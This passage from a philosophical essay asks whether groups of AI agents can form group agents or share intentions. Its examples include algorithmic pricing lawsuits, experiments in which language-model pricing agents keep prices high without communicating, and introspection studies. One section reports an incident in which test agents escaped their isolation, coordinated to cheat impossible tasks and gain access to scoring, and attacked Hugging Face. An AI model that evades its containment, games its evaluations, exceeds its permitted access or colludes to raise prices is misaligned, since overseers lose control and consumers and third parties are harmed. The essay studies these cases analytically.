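Four agents that schedule a loading dock by agreeing on each decision have an aggregation procedure without an aggregator. But their agreement on each decision doesn't make the decisions consistent. They could all agree to load a lorry at nine and, separately, to close the dock until ten. Whether they have a goal as a group is also unclear. If each agent merely defends its own bookings when the crane breaks, they share a timetable but are not a group agent. They have a much better claim to be one if the protocol makes them rearrange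 the day so that as many lorries as possible still leave on time.

In the loosest arrangement, agents only trade, exchange messages or draw on the same resource. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) mentions two simple pricing programs on Amazon that kept reacting to each other's prices until both set the price of a biology textbook at $24 million. Each program followed its own rule, but the two had no shared goal that such a price could serve.

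An AI ecosystem with no single aggregator can still combine its agents' inputs. If a hundred agents buy and sell computing time, the price reflects all their bids, and a rise leads some of them to postpone less urgent work. So the market has a procedure in the broad sense, but like the Iowa election market, it has no goal of its own.

### Three firms and one order

Three retailers of garden furniture, Alder, Birch and Cedar, let their AI agents buy together because a supplier offers a discount on large orders. The agents publish their votes on each question and follow the majority. Each agent accepts that they should place the order if and only if the supplier is sound and demand will hold. Birch's agent trusts the supplier but forecasts a wet summer, while Cedar's expects good sales but has found that the supplier owes money.

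| | Supplier is sound? | Demand will hold? | Place the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's agent | yes | yes | yes |
| Birch's agent | yes | no | no |
| Cedar's agent | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The votes have the same pattern as in the breach of contract case. Judges would probably notice the conflict because they have to write a single judgment, but here different programs act on different results. A payments program reads that the supplier is sound and pays to reserve time at the factory. A logistics program reads that demand will hold and rents a warehouse. The purchasing program reads that the vote on the order failed and buys nothing. The firms have now paid for factory time and a warehouse that they can't use.

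The ecosystem has rented somewhere to put the furniture but has not ordered any, so we can't explain its behaviour by saying that it intends to buy the furniture or that it intends not to. The three majorities are aggregate attitudes, and together with the programs that read them, they explain everything that happened. A group agent could occasionally make such a mistake, but nothing in this arrangement would correct it or make the next one less likely.

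The ecosystem can hold an intention only if its way of deciding takes account of how the questions are connected. At present, each agent knows that the order depends on the supplier and on demand, but the vote count does not reflect this.

The agents also need a way to settle conflicts. Under a premise-based procedure, they would vote only on the supplier and demand, and the result would be to place the order. Each agent could derive that result from the published votes, so they would still need no central program. Or the protocol could reopen the questions whenever the results clash, which would give Cedar's agent a chance to share what it knew about the supplier's debts.

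Finally, the payments and logistics programs would have to follow the decision on the order until the agents reopened the matter. If Birch's agent could quietly cancel its share, the vote would be more like a forecast of what the three firms might buy.

With these additions, we can reasonably say that the ecosystem intends to buy the furniture. List and Pettit would also want the ecosystem to have a standing goal, such as keeping all three shops stocked cheaply, and some way of pursuing it if the factory burned down.

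Rivalry between the firms makes this harder. Under the premise-based procedure, Birch's agent could block the order by voting that the supplier was unsound even if it believed otherwise, just as Moen's judge could vote against her real opinion. A judge has a professional duty not to do this, whereas Birch may have told its agent to put Birch first. The firms could sign a contract that penalises withdrawal, since List and Pettit allow incentives to replace loyalty, but the penalty would not stop an agent from misreporting its beliefs.

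### Organised groups as a kind of artificial intelligence

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that group agents are a special case of AI systems, with social instead of electronic "hardware". Companies and robots both tend to combine inputs from several sources, and both need to be rational as a whole to function well. If electronic systems and groups of agents can both be agents, nothing in his account rules out a group of AI agents being an agent too. List notes that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems have mostly asked how agents interact, and less often whether the whole system is an agent.

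His conditions still exclude most ecosystems. He doesn't count workers on strike or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good as a group agent, so AI agents wouldn't become one merely by cooperating. Disagreement among them wouldn't prevent them from being a group agent, provided that we need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

List also rejects the view that being an agent consists in being interpretable as one. He holds that an agent must really have beliefs and goals, and that successful interpretation is evidence that it does. Passing a behavioural test like that of Jørgensen and colleagues would therefore be good evidence that an ecosystem is an agent, but one could still look for the beliefs and goals themselves. In the furniture case, an engineer could check whether the programs read their instructions from the decision on the order or from the separate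 votes.

He adds that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, whereas people merely cause an AI system to have its attitudes, for example by designing it. If the three buying agents formed a group agent, its attitudes would depend on theirs, as a court's attitudes depend on those of its judges. The firms' managers would have influenced the group's attitudes without being members.

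### Whether collective agents are forming among AI systems

Hammond and colleagues distinguish between the abilities and the goals that a group of AI systems might acquire. To illustrate an ability, they imagine systems that separately plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Together, these systems could design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. This wouldn't require the combined system to have a goal of its own, because a person could supply one.

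Hammond and colleagues illustrate a collective goal with a set of moderation programs on a social network that gradually shift users' political views, although each program only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content. They apply Dennett's predictive test. A steady shift in opinion would not be enough on its own to show that the programs have a goal, since it could be a side effect. The case would be stronger if the network blocked one way of shifting opinion and the programs together found another.

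In 2025 they called such possibilities speculative. They knew of simple robots that, like termites, build large structures without central coordination, but they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents such as those built on language models.

Jørgensen and colleagues also worry that simple AI systems might form a "super-agent" by accident. They note that a group can coordinate well without a leader, like an improvising jazz ensemble, and that its members can have different aims, like buyers and sellers in a market. AI agents may also be able to act as one more easily than people can, because some will deal with copies of themselves or can read one another's code. Two copies of one model could each expect the other to choose as it does, and so coordinate without a vote. Agents that different companies build on different models have less reason to expect each other to choose alike.

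### Competitors that share a pricing service

Pricing is a good practical case because firms already let software set or recommend their prices. In the United States, RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and Cendyn owns software that recommends room rates to hotels. Renters and hotel guests have sued, alleging that competitors give such software confidential data and that it uses everyone's data to recommend a price to each, which would make it an aggregator.

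Whether the hotels and the software form a group agent depends partly on what the software is designed to maximise. If it calculates the prices that would earn the hotels the most in total, and the hotels charge those prices, they behave much like branches of one company. If it calculates the best price for each hotel given what the others are likely to charge, it is more like a consultant who advises several rivals.

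American courts ask instead whether the competitors made an agreement. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels To Proceed* explains that lawyers picture such a conspiracy as a wheel. The software company is the hub, its customers are the spokes, and an agreement among the customers is the rim. Without that agreement, there are only separate contracts. The agreement resembles a joint intention more than a group agent, because each firm must do its part in a plan it believes the others share.

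Two federal appeals courts have ruled differently in cases about the same hotel software. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against hotels in Las Vegas, because using the same software was not enough to suggest an agreement. According to Mondaq's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, the court added that its analysis "might change" if the software company had also shared the hotels' confidential information among them. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit allowed a case against hotels in Atlantic City to proceed. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* reports that the guests alleged that the software combined the hotels' current private data and that the hotels accepted about 90% of its recommendations. The court found it plausible that each hotel had joined a common plan while knowing that its rivals would not undercut it, but made no finding about how the software works.

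The RealPage cases have mostly ended in settlements. In 2023 a federal court in Tennessee refused to dismiss the renters' claims. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* reports that the court thought the best evidence of an agreement was that each landlord gave RealPage its data knowing that competitors had to do the same. In October 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reported that a judge had approved settlements of about $360 million. The landlords who settled deny wrongdoing, and a July notice from the renters' lawyers (Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld, 2026) states that the court has not decided who is right.

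RealPage also settled with the US Department of Justice, on terms a judge approved in May 2026. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, the company must stop using confidential data to help landlords set rents, but it did not have to admit wrongdoing. Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* explains the department's position that competitors can break the law through shared software without ever contacting one another. The settlements do not establish whether the landlords had any joint intention. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* still found significant differences among the courts.

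### Pricing agents that never communicate

Algorithms can also reach high prices without a shared service. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026) notes that margins in such markets rose when both competitors had adopted the software but not when only one had.

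Lee also had language models run four competing firms in a simulated market. Each unit cost 1 to make. If each firm set its price to maximise its own profit in a single round, given its rivals' prices, all four would charge about 1.33, while a single owner of all four would charge about 2.05. Lee instructed each model to maximise its own firm's long-run profit and did not mention coordination. The models were shown up to 20 rounds of past prices but could not communicate.

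When Anthropic's Claude ran all four firms, they made 79% of the extra profit that a single owner could make compared with competing firms. The figure was 72% for Google's Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms run by OpenAI's GPT made none of it, because their prices drifted above even 2.05 and drove away too many customers. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

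One could describe the four Claude firms as an agent that aims to maximise their total profit. This predicts their high prices fairly well, but each firm's concern for its own profit can explain them too. If one firm cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged 2.05, its profit for the round would rise from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's would fall to 0.08. The rivals would then have good reason to cut their prices as well, so a firm that looked ahead could decide to leave its price unchanged. If List is right about the burden of proof, we should prefer this simpler explanation.

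In markets that mixed the models, Gemini set the highest prices, but the other models undercut it slightly and DeepSeek earned the most. This is further evidence that the models were not acting as a group that cared only about its total profit, because such a group would have no reason to care which member collected it.

The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high against copies of themselves if they chose a price every round after seeing the full history, including the rival's prices. Agents that saw only summaries of their own past profits, and occasionally adjusted the odds of charging each price, moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

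*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because an agent that cares less about future profits is more tempted to undercut its rivals.

The best evidence for something like a group agent comes from simpler learning programs. Lee describes work by Calvano and colleagues in which such programs punished a rival that cut its price and then returned to the high price. List and Pettit look for this kind of self-correction, and it happened with nobody in charge. But restoring one price is a narrow ability. In another experiment Lee describes, two language models divided a market, each giving up the product that the other could make more cheaply. A group that could switch between punishing price cuts and dividing the market when circumstances changed would be a much stronger candidate for group agency.

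### Attributing intentions when there is no group agent

Even if a market of pricing agents has no intentions of its own, its participants may. A single agent can intend to hold its price at 2.10 and match any rival that drops below 2.00, as in a sample plan that Lee gives. That intention is about the agent's own price, not about everyone charging 2.10. The agent's stated plan is also weak evidence of what it intends, because a language model's explanation may not reflect what produced its action. For simpler programs, Hammond and colleagues think it may be hard to speak of an intent to collude.

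List holds that people can be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. Their intentions vary as much as their roles. A hotel manager who buys a pricing service because she expects her rivals to follow it too has an intention that involves them, which is roughly what the courts look for. A shopkeeper who tells a pricing agent to make money intends only that. If she notices a year later that her agent and her neighbour's have kept prices high, and leaves hers running for that reason, she intends to keep profiting from them, but she still has no agreement with her neighbour. Similarly, a designer who has read Bichler and colleagues and chooses the set-up that keeps prices high has an intention that an unsuspecting designer lacks.

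Sometimes these intentions seem too slight for the harm. Even then, List rejects blaming the ecosystem by the kind of inference Schmid used when he concluded from the drowning that the strangers on the beach were an agent. A hurricane does not become responsible for the damage it causes just because nobody else is. To be responsible, something must be an agent that can judge right and wrong, have the relevant information and control what it does. A market that cannot decide as a whole, and in which no participant controls the others' prices, does not meet these conditions.

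Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal agency from moral agency, so the law could treat an AI system as an agent without supposing it has a conscience. Fourie cites security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which nobody has ascribed an AI system's unauthorised actions to a particular agent. Legal status might give injured people someone to sue, but it would not give an ecosystem intentions, just as registering a company with no staff or plans does not give the company intentions.

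List would let autonomous AI systems make high-stakes decisions only if the systems, or legal representatives who take over their responsibility, are fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring AI systems to be moral agents asks too much, and that transferring liability works only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. Markets add another difficulty, because each representative can truthfully say that her agent could not have kept prices high alone. In Lee's mixed markets, a regulator who punished the firm that led prices up would miss the firm that gained most.

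List also considers strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for the harm their systems cause, regardless of fault. No one then has to find an intention, but someone still has to decide how much each owner or operator pays.

In some cases nobody intended the result. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues report that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash, although later studies concluded that they did not cause it. Each program followed its own trading strategy, and there is no reason to think that the programs, their owners or the market as a whole intended a crash. A firm could still be at fault for running a program with no limit on its losses.

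## Plural-subject accounts applied to AI ecosystems

On Gilbert's and Schmid's accounts, two people can share an intention without a settled way of making decisions. If AI agents can do the same, two agents in a market could share an intention even if the market as a whole has none. But Gilbert and Schmid wrote about people, and their accounts require more of each participant than accounts based on aggregation procedures do.

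### Whether AI agents can commit jointly

Suppose two removal firms, Dale and Elm, use AI agents to plan their journeys. Dale's agent writes, "Shall we share a lorry to Bristol on Thursday?" and Elm's agent answers, "Yes, let's." Between two people, this exchange would normally create a joint commitment.

Gilbert requires each party to be really ready for the commitment. A language model may produce "Yes, let's" only because such questions usually get that answer in the text it learned from. People's words don't guarantee readiness either, and we often judge it by what they do next. Suppose an hour later someone offers Elm's agent a cheaper lorry. If the agent recalculates and takes the offer, its "yes" was little more than a prediction of what it would do. If it treats Thursday's plan as settled and asks Dale's agent to release it from that plan, it has a state that plays the role of readiness.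 A functionalist like List could count this state as real readiness, but someone who thinks readiness requires consciousness could not, however the agent behaved.

Common knowledge looks easier to achieve, because the two agents can keep a shared record that both constantly consult. This avoids the trouble List's generals had with their messenger. But the record contains only what each agent wrote, so Dale's agent can't see whether Elm has privately told its own agent to abandon any agreement that stops benefiting Elm.

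The parties must also be answerable to each other. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the demanding conditions for moral agency. That doesn't settle whether AI systems can be answerable in this way, because the obligations created by a joint commitment are not specifically moral. If two six-year-olds agree to build a sandcastle and one wanders off, the other is entitled to complain, though neither is yet a full moral agent. Elm's agent would at least have to understand that it couldn't cancel alone, and recognise "But we agreed on Thursday" as a claim on it rather than as information about Dale's preferences.

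### Joint intentions for software agents

Computer scientists were trying to define joint commitments for artificial agents long before there were language models. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes 1990) begins with a driver, A, who leads another driver, B, until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part, and both know this. But if A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and his intention doesn't require him to tell B before speeding off. Even the possibility of this causes trouble, because B may misread an unexpected turn as a sign that A is lost and make other plans.

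Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint commitment to a goal p, which the agents have for some reason q, by three conditions:

1. The agents mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible or that q no longer holds, they go on mutually believing that each has p as a "weak goal".

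Levesque and colleagues define a joint intention as agents' joint commitment to do something while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. This explains why people working together say things like "Ready" and "Uh-huh". An agent has p as a weak goal if it is still pursuing p, or if it has privately concluded that p is achieved or impossible and wants to make this mutually believed. From these definitions, they prove that an agent that reaches such a conclusion must keep trying to tell the other. If A and B are driving in convoy, for example, B has to signal to A before he turns off for home.

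This definition captures much of what Gilbert describes. Neither driver may leave silently, and the condition about q lets them dissolve the commitment together, for example when they agree that a deadline has passed. But the definition covers only what the agents believe and want. If B drives off without a signal, A lacks useful information, but the definition doesn't imply that B owed him that information or that A has the standing to complain.

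It also implies that a joint commitment can never be broken. The third condition covers the future, so if B loses interest halfway, the condition was false from the start and the two were never jointly committed. For Gilbert, José is still committed when he stops on the way to the bank, which is why Marta can rebuke him.

The two accounts also differ about suspicion. If Dale's agent suspects that Elm's doesn't really share the goal, the agents lack the mutual belief that Levesque and colleagues require for a joint commitment. Levesque and colleagues apply this to international treaties, which usually depend on ways of checking what the other side is doing. On Gilbert's account, once two parties have openly committed themselves, later doubts don't release either of them. Agents that work for rival firms will often have reason to be suspicious, so they could more easily stay jointly committed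 in Gilbert's sense than in Levesque and colleagues' sense, provided that they can be parties to a joint commitment.

A programmer could bring the model closer to Gilbert's account by adding a rule that agents must ask for release and answer complaints. The model also assumes that every agent knows its own beliefs and goals perfectly, which would be harder to ensure.

### Whether language models know what they intend

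Schmid doesn't require perfect self-knowledge, but he thinks an intention is mine because I can know it in a special way. The first function of this knowledge, self-identification, may be the easiest for an AI agent. If an agent can think "I intend to book the lorry" at all, it needn't first work out who intends this, even if it is one of a thousand copies of a model and doesn't know which one. "We intend" is less secure, because Dale's agent may be writing to a script that answers "Yes, let's" to everything, much as the man in the earlier example tried to move a table with a display dummy.

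The second function, self-validation, is knowing one's intentions without evidence. Researchers look for something similar in language models by testing whether a model describes itself better than an outside observer with the same information can.

Studies conflict on whether a model can predict or explain itself better than another model can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models could learn to explain their own internal workings better than other models could, even when those models were more capable. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned from the same data about both,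 and neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models know their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. A model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature, and then other models judged that temperature from the prompt and the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the first model had no advantage over the others.

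Other experiments change a model's internal state and test whether the model detects the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in Anthropic's Claude models, then added that pattern while the model was doing something else. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the change and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything that could have revealed the concept to them.

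Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Schmid's concerns. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's answer, and Claude disowned it as an accident. When he also added the internal pattern for "bread" before the word appeared, Claude accepted it as intended. So Claude seems to check its earlier internal states to decide whether it meant to say a word. This check can go wrong, since Claude claimed a word that Lindsey had chosen.

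Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the first experiment can't show whether a model notices that someone has altered its internal state or only that something is unusual. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported an alteration in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models.

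They also re-examined a test in which models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' internal states. One set of labels recorded how strongly a model's factual knowledge outweighed a false claim in the prompt. With three labels to choose from, Google's Gemma 3-27B had been right 48% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the names in the question was right 57% of the time, so the task didn't require access to the model's internal states.

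Results for smaller models are equally mixed. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that when researchers simply asked a 32-billion-parameter model whether they had injected a concept, injecting one raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that an injection made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which entirely explained its apparent success at detecting injections. Yet when they made the change in an early part of the network, the model identified which of ten sentences they had altered up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance.

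These experiments suggest that some models have patchy access to some of their states. None of the experiments shows that a model knows its intentions as people normally do, and several used small or older models.

They may also be testing for the wrong thing, because noticing an injected concept is a kind of inner observation, and Schmid denies that people know their intentions by observing themselves. A woman who decides to resign knows what she intends because she has decided, and she would know it just as well if she couldn't detect a change in her brain. A more relevant test would be whether the same process leads a model to say "I'll book the lorry" and to book it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a criterion of this kind, that a model's decisions and its reports about them share the same computation.

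Self-commitment, the third function, also depends on whether a model's plan influences what it does next. If it doesn't, the model can output the plan and be indifferent to it. Schmid thinks someone who knowingly intends something cannot be indifferent to it.

Even an agent with all this would know only its own intentions. Two copies of one model might predict each other very well, because each could use what it would do itself as a guide. But identical twins who can guess each other's plans don't thereby have a shared plan. Self-authorisation, the fourth function, would require the agents to form their intentions jointly.

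### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to the agents' messages and to about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

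OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they tried to find a way to cheat. About 700 joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

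Some of their exchanges closely resemble Gilbert's examples. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent wrote "please honor commit" and argued that the result would help hundreds of others and that the first agent had little to lose. The first agent said its gut feeling was against going ahead, but it thought fairness required the experiment and concluded, "We'll honor." METR could not confirm that the agent ran it.

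The second agent had other arguments, so the promise may not have made the difference. But it did appeal to the promise, as Marta might with José, and the first agent gave fairness as one of its reasons. A sceptic could say that the agents were copying how people talk, or that OpenAI had trained them to cooperate. One researcher told METR that it had done so for certain cases. Parents also train children to keep promises, though, and that doesn't make those promises fake. The sceptic would have to show that the words didn't influence what the agents did.

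METR's evidence suggests that these rules often influenced what agents did. Agents posted HOLD to make others wait and VETO to block a plan. In one team, an agent found that a file only its teammate was supposed to replace had disappeared. It considered whether breaking that rule would be worse than leaving the file missing, announced a countdown so that others could object, and replaced the file when nobody did. When the teammate returned, it thanked the agent for taking over. The rules worked badly elsewhere. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, and another reacted angrily when someone ignored its HOLD.

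The agents also did what Levesque and colleagues would expect. After Hugging Face shut them out, one agent told the board that its access no longer worked, although it could have stopped without telling anyone. When another agent agreed to report on a dangerous test and then fell silent, the others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

This is fairly good evidence that pairs and small teams had something like joint commitments. The evidence that all 700 shared one is weaker. METR had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. Agents can have the same aim without being jointly committed to it. METR had no time to check the classifications in detail, and it warns that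 its AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

The agents' use of "we" does little to show whether they form a plural subject. One agent, considering whether to give up its own task, wrote that "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance". It used "our" for itself and "team" for the group.

Schmid's test is whether a member's word about what "we" intend carries more weight than an observer's. Someone reading the logs could know better than the agents what had already happened. The agent that set up the main board apparently thought that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, and didn't realise how much it had inspired them.

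Decisions about what to do next were different, because only participants could make them. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. An investigator with a perfect copy of the logs could have reported that the question was open but could not have settled it. The agents had the same advantage over the investigator that the two friends had over the waiter who overheard them.

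The veto could still be a matter of access rather than authority, because anyone able to post on the board could have typed VETO under any name. Some agents began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally posted as another, and at least 19 had published keys for this by the end of 13 July. They evidently cared whether an instruction came from the agent it named. But a signature shows only that the same agent wrote two messages, not that the agent helped form the plan or that the others accepted its right to decide.

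In small teams, an agent's report of what "we" were about to do could carry some of the authority Schmid describes. Few agents could have spoken with that authority for all 700, just as Schmid can't speak for his department about a decision he has missed.

The incident is only a partial model of a multi-party ecosystem, because one developer ran all the agents. About 95% were copies of one research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks, which METR suggests may be why they immediately understood very terse messages. Agents built and instructed by different firms would have less in common and more reason to distrust one another.

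### Groups that include people

Suppose the owners of Dale and Elm have never heard of each other, and each has told her agent only to cut costs. If the agents agree to share a lorry, that doesn't make the owners a "we". Neither owner has shown the other that she is ready to commit to anything, and neither can say "We're sending a lorry to Bristol" as someone who helped decide it. The law might still hold both firms to the agreement. But Fourie describes legal agency as the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting, even unintentionally, so a binding contract wouldn't show that the owners shared an intention.

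The owners might instead have met and agreed to let their agents arrange shared journeys. This would be like Jane telling Tom to decide where they go on holiday. When the agents settle on Thursday, the owners are jointly committed to Thursday, even if both are asleep. The owners' agreement explains why neither may back out alone, and it would explain this equally well if a simple timetable program had picked the day. The agents may also have a joint commitment of their own, but that would need separate evidence, such as how they treat each other when a cheaper lorry becomes available.

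It is harder to say whether a person and an AI agent who work together form a plural subject. Suppose a historian spends months writing a book with an agent and tells her publisher, "We've decided to drop the second chapter." If the agent objects to bad changes and she feels she shouldn't alter the plan without consulting it, they behave much like co-authors. But a joint commitment binds both parties, so the agent would need the standing to ask her why if she abandoned the book, and she may well think it has none. In that case, the intention is hers alone and the agent is a very capable assistant.

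A writer working on a book with an AI agent may also mistake it for a partner when it has no intentions at all. She is then like a man who tries to lift a table with a display dummy he takes for a person, except that the agent does its share of the work, which makes her mistake much harder to notice. If she also has a human co-author, the two of them can still intend to write the book together, whether or not the agent has intentions.
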